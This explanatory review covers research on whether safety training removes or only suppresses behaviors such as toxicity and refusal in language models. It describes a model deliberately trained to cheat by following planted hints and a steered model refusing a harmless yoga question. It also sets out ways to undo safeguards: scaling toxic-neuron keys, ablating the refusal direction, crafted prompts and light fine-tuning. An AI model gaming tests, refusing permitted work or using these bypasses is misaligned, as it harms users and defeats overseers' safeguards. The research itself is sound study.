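# Whether Safety Training Suppresses or Removes Unwanted Behaviors in Language Models

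## What it would mean to remove a behavior from a language model

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, avoid abusive text and give honest advice. It comes after the model has learned to write from an enormous body of text that includes insults, scams and bad medical advice. Suppose that such a model finishes one in three angry forum comments with an insult before safety training, and one in a thousand afterward. This drop alone does not show whether the model has lost the ability to produce insults or still has it but rarely uses it.

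Whether a behavior is removed or only suppressed matters because models keep changing after release. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often train released models further to add skills or adapt them to a field, especially when anyone can download the model's files, and that unwanted behavior can emerge or return at any stage. If the parts of the network that produce insults are still there, a later change may bring them back into use, but someone would have to rebuild them if they were gone.

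### How a model gets its behavior

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs the network on a vast collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody chooses what the model learns this way. For example, the model can learn how people insult each other because that helps it predict the next word of a quarrel.

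Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are usually prompts paired with answers the developer wants, and the model is still trained to predict the next token.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers from the model and mark the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Some kinds of reinforcement learning need no raters. In one experiment, He and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for the right option on a multiple-choice question and −1 for a planted wrong one.

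Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of answer pairs but no reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

All of these methods score outputs, so a change to the weights can improve the score either by removing the mechanism that produces insults or by blocking it at the last step.

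### The parts inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each token the network carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the stream as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer takes the stream *h* and does two additions:

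*h′* = *h* + attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function that typically sets many of the results to zero or close to it, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the output to the stream. Researchers have traced much factual recall to MLP layers. Because layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, a late layer can cancel what an early layer wrote while the early layer continues to write it.

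The numbers in the stream are the model's activity, and they change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. At any moment the activity is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Some properties of the text seem to vary along a line in that space, called a *direction*, and projecting the activity onto it measures how strongly the property is present. Refusal is the best-known example of such a property in safety research.

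Single neurons are poor units of study because they often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a feature, or latent, and people label it by looking at the text that activates it. Barez and colleagues say the idea that models represent concepts as directions is a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and warn that many features may have no causal role.

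Researchers test what a piece of a model's activity causes by changing it. Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the stream while the model runs, so that the activity *h* becomes *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. The direction is often the average activity on one kind of prompt minus the average on another. Activation patching copies activity from one run or model into another. If a polite reply turns into an insult when a researcher copies in one layer's output from an insulting run, that output helps cause the insult.

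### Knowledge, capability and disposition

Debates about whether training "removed" something often confuse a model's knowledge, capability and disposition. In the case of insults, knowledge includes what an insult is and which words hurt, capability is the ability to write one, and disposition is the tendency to write one in ordinary use.

They can come apart, as He and colleagues showed with a model organism, meaning a model deliberately trained to show one fault so that researchers can study it. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. They counted a case as cheating only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the planted option with it. The rate rose from 26.1% before this training to 70.3% after it. In each of those cases the model could give the right answer, so what the hint exposed was a disposition.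 (Accuracy without hints also fell, from 57.5% to 45.5%, so the training did some damage to capability as well.)

Counting outputs measures what a model tends to do. Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model lose specified knowledge or skills. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) argue that testing these methods on ordinary output measures the model's tendency to use the knowledge and misses whatever is hidden. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) go further in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, arguing that methods like RLHF discourage unwanted capabilities on common inputs but leave them intact.

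A model that refuses well must retain some knowledge of harm. To refuse a request for a cruel message to a classmate, it has to tell cruelty from teasing. Finding that a safety-trained model still represents insults internally is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the training failed. How much knowledge the model needs depends on the harm. Recognizing a request for a nerve agent takes much less chemistry than answering it, so a developer could reasonably want to remove the recipe but keep the model's ability to recognize the request. Recognizing and writing insults probably take much the same knowledge, so the main thing to change is the model's disposition to write them.

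### Suppression and removal

Training removes a behavior from a language model if it eliminates the internal parts that produce the behavior, so that bringing it back takes about as much training as teaching it for the first time. If training makes the behavior less frequent but leaves those parts usable, it has only suppressed the behavior.

The definition depends on how hard a behavior is to bring back because nobody can tell by inspecting a model's weights whether the behavior is gone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a model, unlike a database, has no separate entry to find and delete. The paper uses "removal" more narrowly, to mean taking data out of the training set and training a new model, and notes that even this guarantees nothing about outputs. A model that never saw a copyrighted image of Spiderman might still draw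 something like him, because models generalize. So removing a behavior puts a model where it would be if it had never been taught the behavior, but doesn't make the behavior impossible.

Deeb and Roger give a stricter definition for facts. For example, if a model knows whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, unlearning has removed the answer if the final weights would be the same, apart from chance, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, meaning that the weights *θ*, after the unlearning process *U*, share no information with the answer *Y*. This definition works only for facts that nobody could guess. A habit of insulting people has no alternative answer, so for behaviors the amount of training needed to relearn them is a more usable measure.

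*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser definition, counting a capability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning can. Under a definition based on how much training it takes to relearn a capability, many of these are only suppressed.

### Four ways to test a fix

A researcher can try to read a fact out of a model by training a probe, usually a simple linear classifier, to predict the fact from the model's internal activity. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested how far to trust this method by using small models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birth cities of invented people. Some copies never learned the cities of 48 of these people. Other copies learned all the cities and were then trained to stop giving those 48 answers, with their lower layers frozen so that the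 facts were certain to remain.

Counting correct answers separated the hiding models from the never-taught ones little better than chance, scoring 0.51 to 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Probes on the last layer scored 0.81 to 0.89. Another difference was easy to check without looking inside the models. Every treated model gave a person's true birthplace a far lower probability than the never-taught model did, although a model that never learned the birthplace would not be expected to rank the true city especially low.

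A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may not use it. A probe for insults may also have found the knowledge that the model uses to refuse. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activity on harmful topics, even though users can still extract the hidden knowledge with crafted prompts.

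**Restoring the behavior with a small internal edit.** If changing a handful of numbers in a model brings a behavior back, most of its machinery must have survived, because such a small edit could hardly contain the behavior itself. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training pushed a signal in a toy network below the threshold at which an output unit responds. Resetting one parameter, a bias, to its earlier value partly exposed the signal again. The same edit did nothing when training had also been free to change the internal representation, so a failed edit may only mean that the researcher edited the wrong place. The paper does not show that language models follow the same pattern. Steering can also mislead, because a strong enough push can produce the behavior by a route the model would not normally take.

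An unusual prompt can trigger a behavior that training seemed to remove, and testing this requires no access to the model's internals. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simple rephrasing, or five worked examples placed before the question, could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models trained to forget an author's name. When given the standard wording of the answer with only the name left to fill in, the models produced the name about 90% of the time, because the training had mostly suppressed the sentence around it.

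One successful prompt is enough to show that a capability survives, provided the prompt did not supply the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that computer-optimized prompts carry this risk. It estimates that a 100-token optimized prompt can hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to get 55% of the answers right on a common biology test. In one of the paper's experiments, a prompt optimized on a model that had memorized the test raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. Failure to find a working prompt is weak evidence of removal, because no one can try every prompt.

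In the relearning test, a researcher fine-tunes the treated model on examples of the behavior and compares the amount of training it needs with the amount needed by a model that never had the behavior. Suppose a treated model goes back to insulting people after 100 examples, while a comparable model that never learned to insult needs 5,000. The treated model needed only 2% as many examples, which points to suppression. If both needed 5,000, that would point to removal. If the treated model needed 2,000, that would suggest that safety training had destroyed part of the mechanism behind the behavior and left the rest.

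Lee and colleagues ran a real version of this experiment with a small model that had learned English and Korean. They trained it to copy the outputs of a model that had seen only English, until the two behaved almost identically. When they then trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. Its old ability was still easy to recover, even though its behavior had nearly matched that of a model that had never learned Korean.

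Whether retraining restores a removed behavior depends heavily on the training data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited to stop reciting a secret string. Training on the string brought it back in one step, compared with two steps for the unedited model. After fifty steps of training on ordinary text from the same field, the string's probability was still below 0.3%.

Retraining a model to test whether it retains knowledge can also teach it that knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on some questions from a benchmark about fictional authors, which the model predates and so could not have seen. Its accuracy rose on held-out questions that should have been independent. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some of the facts the model was supposed to forget and testing only on others that can't be inferred from them. For facts from pretraining, this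 recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy under every unlearning method they tried. Slow relearning can also be misleading, because some methods aim to obstruct fine-tuning without removing anything.

Probing and relearning tests can disagree. When Kaleem treated the Qwen3 model separately with RMU and NPO (negative preference optimization), probes did about as badly on both treated versions as on a never-taught model. Yet both versions relearned the cities much faster than a never-taught model did. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to their old solution even after probes can no longer read the facts from the model's activity. The models were small, the facts were single words, and the relearning comparison used only one never-taught copy, so the exact speeds deserve little weight. Still, the disagreement means that a probe's failure to find the facts is not enough to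 show that they were removed.

For large models, the harder problem is obtaining a model to compare against. To produce one that never learned to insult anyone, developers would have to filter insults out of the pretraining data and run the full training a second time, which few can afford. Without that model, a researcher can report that a behavior came back after 100 examples but cannot say how many examples a model that had never learned it would have needed.

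## How preference training reduces toxic text

Comparison models can be expensive, but researchers can avoid this expense by studying networks small enough to train from scratch. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using tasks they designed themselves. They found that fine-tuning usually left old abilities intact and added a small amount of processing on top of them.

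In the main task, a small transformer learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a*, which it could already do, and adding one. Afterward it no longer gave correct counts of *a*. But when the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, it counted *a* well again and did worse on *b*. Linear probes could also recover the number of *a*s from its internal activity.

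Jain and colleagues call the added part a *wrapper*. If *f* is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a small correction, often in the later half of the network. The result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, fine-tuning could change the underlying computation if the data offered no shortcut.

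In a more realistic task, small models learned to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist, and then learned to stop writing twists. A control model had never seen a story with a twist. A classifier found twists in 12% of the control's stories, and two of the six models trained to stop writing twists had the same rate. All the models then trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps, those two models wrote twists 56% and 44% of the time, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control.

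This relearning test makes the right comparison, and its results suggest suppression. However, nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each is probably based on about 16 stories, too few to measure the size of the lead. The training loss is firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the treated models reached a lower loss than the control ever did.

### How GPT-2 produces toxic text

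*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined abusive language rather than artificial tasks. (This is not the Lee who ran the Korean relearning experiment.) The study used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and 355 million weights.

The researchers first trained a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, using 561,808 labeled comments and the residual stream in the model's last layer, averaged over each comment. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Since a linear probe is a direction in the residual stream, they could then look for parts of the model that write in that direction.

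They looked in the MLP layers, whose output is a sum over neurons. Each neuron *i* has a key vector *kᵢ*, which determines when it responds, and a value vector *vᵢ*, which it adds to the stream:

MLP(*x*) = Σ*ᵢ* *σ*(*kᵢ* · *x*) *vᵢ*

Here *x* is the stream and *σ* is the activation function, which is GELU in GPT-2. When the stream points the same way as a neuron's key, *k* · *x* is large and the neuron adds a large multiple of its value vector to the stream. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 98,304 in all.

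Adding a value vector to the residual stream makes some next words more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. One in layer 19 promotes curse words, "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

To test whether these vectors help cause toxic text, the researchers subtracted them from the stream while the model wrote. They used 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text from language models, and scored the output with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. Subtracting the layer-19 vector alone lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305.

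### Training with DPO

The researchers then made 24,576 pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation in each pair was the one GPT-2 wrote by always choosing the likeliest next word. For the rejected one, they had GPT-2 write while another method pushed its activity toward the toxicity probe. DPO adjusts the weights to lower this loss, averaged over the pairs:

*L* = −log sigmoid(*β* log *P* − *β* log *N*)

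*P* = *π*(*y*₊ | *w*) / *π*ref(*y*₊ | *w*)

*N* = *π*(*y*₋ | *w*) / *π*ref(*y*₋ | *w*)

Here *w* is the prompt, *y*₊ the preferred continuation and *y*₋ the rejected one. The model in training assigns a continuation probability *π*, and the frozen copy assigns it *π*ref. So *P* measures how much more likely the preferred text has become since training began, and *N* does the same for the rejected text. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

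Before training, the two models are identical, so *P* and *N* are both 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training makes the preferred text twice as likely and the rejected text half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.626 with *β* = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used. The formula has no term for the neurons that promote curse words.

Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Given the opening "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with a curse. The trained model wrote "work" and added that it had long been a fan, although the curse was still its third most likely next word.

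### An offset spread over many neurons

Lee and colleagues compared the model's weights before and after training. Every part of the model, including the toxic key and value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction). But on the same prompts, the toxic neurons were less active. The stream reaching them had shifted by a fairly consistent amount, which Lee and colleagues call an *offset*, and lined up less well with the toxic keys.

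The offset comes from many small changes in earlier layers, mostly to neurons that are nearly inactive. GELU turns negative inputs into small negative activations. An input of −0.25, for example, gives an activation of about −0.1, so the neuron subtracts a tenth of its value vector from the residual stream. If moving the stream in some direction *u* would lower the loss, training can move the neuron's value vector by 0.01 in the opposite direction. The negative activation reverses this change and adds 0.001 to the stream in direction *u*. If 3,000 neurons in a layer change in the same way, together they move the stream by 3.

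These numbers are made up, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern. In the layers leading up to layer 19, most value vectors had moved against the offset. Their activations were slightly negative, so this movement produced a push along the offset. The model's ordinary writing gets hardly any worse because no single neuron changes much.

The offset can sharply reduce a toxic neuron's contribution without changing its key or value vector. The neuron's activation is GELU(*k* · *x*), where GELU(*z*) equals *z* times the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose an angry prompt gives *k* · *x* = 2. The activation is then 2 × 0.977, or about 1.95, so the neuron adds nearly twice its value vector to the residual stream. If the offset lowers *k* · *x* to 0.2, the activation drops to 0.2 × 0.579, or about 0.12, which is 94% lower. Multiplying the key by ten, with the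 offset still in place, returns *k* · *x* to 2 and the activation to 1.95.

In the DPO-trained model, Lee and colleagues took the seven neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe and multiplied their keys by ten. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity stayed at 23.3.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* describes the edit, which multiplies a toxic neuron's key vector *k* by ten, as enlarging the regions of the model's internal space that trigger toxicity. Under the paper's own definition, however, the regions stay the same size. A neuron's region is the set of points where its activation is above zero, which for GELU is the half of the space where *k* · *x* is positive. Multiplying *k* by ten does not change the sign of *k* · *x*, so it only makes the neuron respond more strongly within that half. If the offset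 has pushed *k* · *x* down to −0.2, scaling the key gives −2, and the activation goes from about −0.08 to −0.05. The edit can therefore revive a toxic neuron only where its activation is still slightly above zero.

### Toxic neurons explain only part of the drop

The seven-neuron edit shows that strong activity in toxic neurons is enough to make the model toxic, but it doesn't show that DPO worked by reducing that activity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025). They trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked only by reducing these neurons' activity, the patched model should have produced about as little toxic text as the trained one.

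Patching the toxic neurons reduced toxicity far less than DPO did. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, while patching lowered it only to 0.488, about 3% of DPO's reduction. The share was 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2 medium. These toxicity scores come from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with the ones from Perspective API. An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, gave a figure of 31.8%.

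The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron wrote along the toxicity probe before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons had moved away from toxicity and the others had moved toward it, so the improvement was what remained after a great deal of cancellation. They sorted the neurons that had moved away into four groups, according to whether the value vector pointed toward or against toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. Then they patched the groups into the original model one after another. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

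| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | What DPO changed | Toxicity once this group is patched too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward toxicity | Positive | Adds less toxicity | 0.488 |
| Against toxicity | Negative | Subtracts less "anti-toxicity" | 0.465 |
| Toward toxicity | Negative | Subtracts more toxicity | 0.391 |
| Against toxicity | Positive | Adds more "anti-toxicity" | 0.278 |

"Anti-toxicity" here means a push against toxic words. When the researchers reversed the sign of some of these value vectors, the vectors promoted curses.

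Patching all four groups gave Llama about 85% of the benefit of DPO and Gemma 94%, and it made GPT-2 and Mistral less toxic than their DPO versions. This is good evidence that the effect is distributed, but weaker evidence for four distinct mechanisms. Together the groups contain about half of all the MLP neurons, and Yang and colleagues chose them because they had moved in the right direction, so patching only these neurons was likely to lower toxicity a lot.

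The role of inactive neurons may also differ between models. In GPT-2 medium, 87% of MLP neurons have a negative average activation, compared with about half in the three larger models. The larger models multiply each activation by a gate, which can also be negative. Their negative activations are therefore not necessarily small, so the explanation of how GPT-2 builds its offset may not fully apply to them.

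### Other methods and other behaviors

Like DPO, some other training methods add to old weights more than they overwrite them. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared three ways of teaching a model to decline unsafe requests: supervised fine-tuning on refusals, DPO, and a kind of unlearning that trains the model toward the good answer and away from the bad one. They used an artificial language in which every request combines a task with a subject. To give an English equivalent, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not, so a model has to consider both parts.

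They subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it and studied the difference, Δ*W*, in the first matrix of the late MLP layers. For an input *x*, the trained matrix computes

(*W* + Δ*W*)*x* = *Wx* + Δ*Wx*

The trained model still computed the original output *Wx* but added a term to it. This term was close to zero for safe requests and larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed mostly in directions that *W* could not produce by itself. As a result, the model's activations formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests, and the clusters were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after supervised training. The unsafe cluster was stretched mainly along one line, which fits other research on refusal directions.

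Some of the separation between *W* and Δ*W* follows from the matrix's shape. In a standard transformer, *W* turns *n* numbers into 4*n*, so its outputs can fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions. A random direction would have about 87% of its length outside that quarter. The more telling result is that ordinary instruction training, the baseline, produced changes that stayed closer to the old outputs.

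An intervention supports the same account. When Jain and colleagues added larger or smaller multiples of Δ*W* to the old weights, behavior changed mainly on unsafe requests. Adding more than the full Δ*W* made the supervised version harder to trick without hurting performance on safe requests. They also found similar clusters when they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The chat versions had also received other training, though, so not every difference comes from safety training.

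*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, June 2026) examines political slant, where the developer wants balance rather than refusal. It compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which has been through instruction training and RLHF. In the Instruct model, a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress separated Republican from Democratic tweets with a score of 0.935 (chance is 0.5). Tam then gave both models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and measured where their activity fell along the probe's direction. The scores covered a range of 1.753 in the base model and about 0.4 in the Instruct model, with standard deviations of 0.235 and 0.07. The base model often finished the sentences as an advocate would, while the Instruct model listed several points of view.

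Tam also found five sparse autoencoder features that responded to recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. They were occasionally active in the base model but never in the Instruct model across the 84 prompts. Steering the base model along the anti-Biden feature made it call federal diversity programs "a joke", while the Instruct model gave a neutral description under the same steering.

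Tam concludes from this that RLHF left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output. It is well supported that the structure remains in the Instruct model, which still distinguishes the parties, as it must to summarize both sides fairly. But the claim that the connection was cut is too strong. In Tam's earlier work, pushing the Instruct model along the full partisan direction produced slanted text, so some connection must remain. The single features also had much weaker effects, moving the partisan score by less than 1.5 at the strongest setting, while the full direction moved it by 12.

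The comparison between the two models is also less certain because Tam trained the probe only on the Instruct model. Tam warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. Part of the apparent compression could come from the two models organizing their activity differently.

### Unchanged weights and restored behavior

Small changes to a model's weights can add up, so they aren't enough to show that the machinery for toxic text survived training. Suppose a key vector *k* has 1,024 entries of size 0.1, and training moves each one by 0.001. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0.99995. But if the entries of the stream *x* have size 1 and all the moves push *k* · *x* in the same direction, it changes by about 1. This is enough to take a neuron's activation from 0.84 to zero.

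Without further training Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of its MLP neurons by just 1% each, always in the direction that should reduce toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, but the model's continuations matched real Wikipedia text less closely.

The training settings also made large changes to the weights unlikely. Lee and colleagues trained on 6,000 pairs in batches of four, or about 1,500 steps, with a learning rate of one millionth. Their optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so even a weight that moved in the same direction every time would have changed by only about 0.0015.

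Other kinds of training also leave most weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were the same to within a tiny tolerance. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through problems by reinforcement learning. If training can add that much skill while leaving most weights unchanged, it might also destroy a skill that way.

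Restoring the behavior is much better evidence of suppression. Lee and colleagues restored it by choosing seven of the model's 98,304 neurons and scaling them up tenfold. That choice takes about 104 bits to specify, which is far too little information to hold a vocabulary of insults and the knowledge of when to use them.

The edited model may produce toxic text differently from the original. Scaling the keys tenfold can drive the seven neurons well past their old activations, and the patching results suggest that toxic neurons account for only a minority of DPO's effect. Scaling the same keys in the original model would show how much toxicity the amplification adds by itself. But the case for suppression requires only that the value vectors still promote toxic text when activated.

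Retraining restores toxicity less completely. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 medium with DPO, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the score to 0.357, reversing a little under half of the drop, while a thousand harmless examples raised it only to 0.237. In Gemma-2B, DPO lowered the score from 0.486 to 0.244, and fine-tuning on either the toxic or the harmless examples raised it to 0.304, reversing about a quarter of the drop.

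Ten examples brought back half of the toxicity. This looks like suppression, because ten examples seem very few to teach a model abuse from nothing. However, the study didn't include a model that had never learned to write abuse for comparison. More examples might have brought back the other half, or DPO might have removed some of the ability.

### Why the change is spread so thinly

The wrappers in the counting models were in a handful of neurons, while DPO spread its effect across most of the network. Lee and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty explains the difference. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and RLHF methods commonly use it to penalize a model for moving its output probabilities too far from those of the starting model. In DPO, the frozen copy and the constant *β* provide this penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty,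 so it may be able to make large changes in one place. Yang and colleagues also give the penalty as the likely reason the weights moved so little.

Evidence from Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that the KL penalty has little effect on how many weights change. They trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning with and without the penalty, and the share of unchanged weights was 69.8% with it and 68.8% without. Another model, trained without a KL penalty, still had its changes spread fairly evenly over the layers. How closely the training text resembled the model's own output mattered far more. DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% of the weights unchanged. In the toxicity experiment, GPT-2 had generated both continuations in every pair, so its weights might have stayed close to their starting values even without a penalty.

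This does not settle the conjecture, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted how many weights changed, and the conjecture is also about how large the changes are. Testing it properly would require repeating the toxicity training with penalties of different strengths and checking whether the offset is concentrated in fewer neurons as the penalty weakens.

### What small models leave open

The most detailed account of how DPO reduces toxicity comes from a model with 355 million parameters, and the largest model in these studies to have its neurons patched has 8 billion. Across the four models, the share of the effect explained by toxic neurons does not rise or fall steadily with size, so these results cannot be used to estimate the share in a much larger model.

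Toxicity is also fairly easy to locate in a model because much of it depends on particular words. A more capable model can write cruel text without those words, and a probe that mostly detects profanity could miss it. Even in GPT-2 medium, a single direction may not be enough to represent toxicity. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity into three directions, roughly for strong profanity, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of the value vectors pointed toward toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another.

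The amount of training may matter as much as the size of the model. GPT-2 stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs at a very low learning rate, while commercial developers train for longer and use several methods in turn. In the counting experiments, a higher learning rate sometimes changed the old computation itself. Heavier safety training could also change the computation that produces toxic text, and experiments with this little training would not reveal it.

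## Refusal as a direction in the model's internal activity

DPO made GPT-2 less toxic by shifting the residual stream slightly, so that the neurons promoting curses responded less. Refusal also seems to depend on a shift in the residual stream, but one large enough to find by simple averaging. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) covers 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model, the researchers found one direction that worked much like a switch for refusal.

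### Finding and testing the direction

A chat model reads each request inside a template, whose fixed tokens mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. By the time the model processes the tokens after the request, it has read the whole request but has not yet written a word. Arditi and colleagues recorded the residual stream at these tokens for 128 harmful requests, such as one for a computer virus, and 128 harmless ones, such as one for a Memorial Day speech. They then subtracted one average from the other:

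*r* = (1/128) Σ *x*(harmful) − (1/128) Σ *x*(harmless)

Here *x* is the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The difference in means, *r*, points from the average *x* for harmless requests to the average *x* for harmful ones.

Each combination of layer and position gives its own *r*. To choose one, the researchers tested them all on 64 more requests. They kept the one whose removal reduced refusal most, considering only directions that caused refusal when added and barely changed the model's responses to harmless requests when removed. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the first word of a typical refusal, such as the "I" in "I cannot".

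To remove the direction, they subtracted the part of the stream that lies along it:

*x′* = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂* · *x*)

The vector *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. For example, if *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8) and *x* = (2, 1), then *r̂* · *x* = 2, and subtracting 2*r̂* from *x* gives *x′* = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r̂*. Removing this component is called *directional ablation*. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every token so that later layers could not reintroduce the direction. For the opposite test, they added *r* to the stream at a single layer.

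The 100 harmful requests used to test ablation came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark covering ten categories including fraud, malware and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B, for instance, wrote a defamatory article about a president's drug addiction, which it had declined to do before ablation. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

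The researchers also showed that the edit can be made permanent. They tested the permanent version on 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, and used a separate model to judge whether each answer was harmful. Some tests included the developer's system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation.

| Model | Harmful answers before the edit | After the edit | After the edit, without a system prompt |
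|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The edit did little damage to other abilities. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and grade-school math, most of the 13 models scored about the same as before, though Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% in math. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Some of its questions are about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

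### Suppressed answers

These results are strong evidence that safety training had suppressed harmful answers without removing the models' ability to write them. Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from requests alone, without showing the models any harmful answers, so the edit could not have taught them what to write. The models must already have had that ability, and it was separable from the signal that made them refuse.

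Ablation can't give a model an ability it lacks. When Arditi and colleagues asked the edited Gemma 7B for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a harmless recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which are roughly the ingredients of a bath bomb. The model no longer refused, but it may not have been able to give a real answer.

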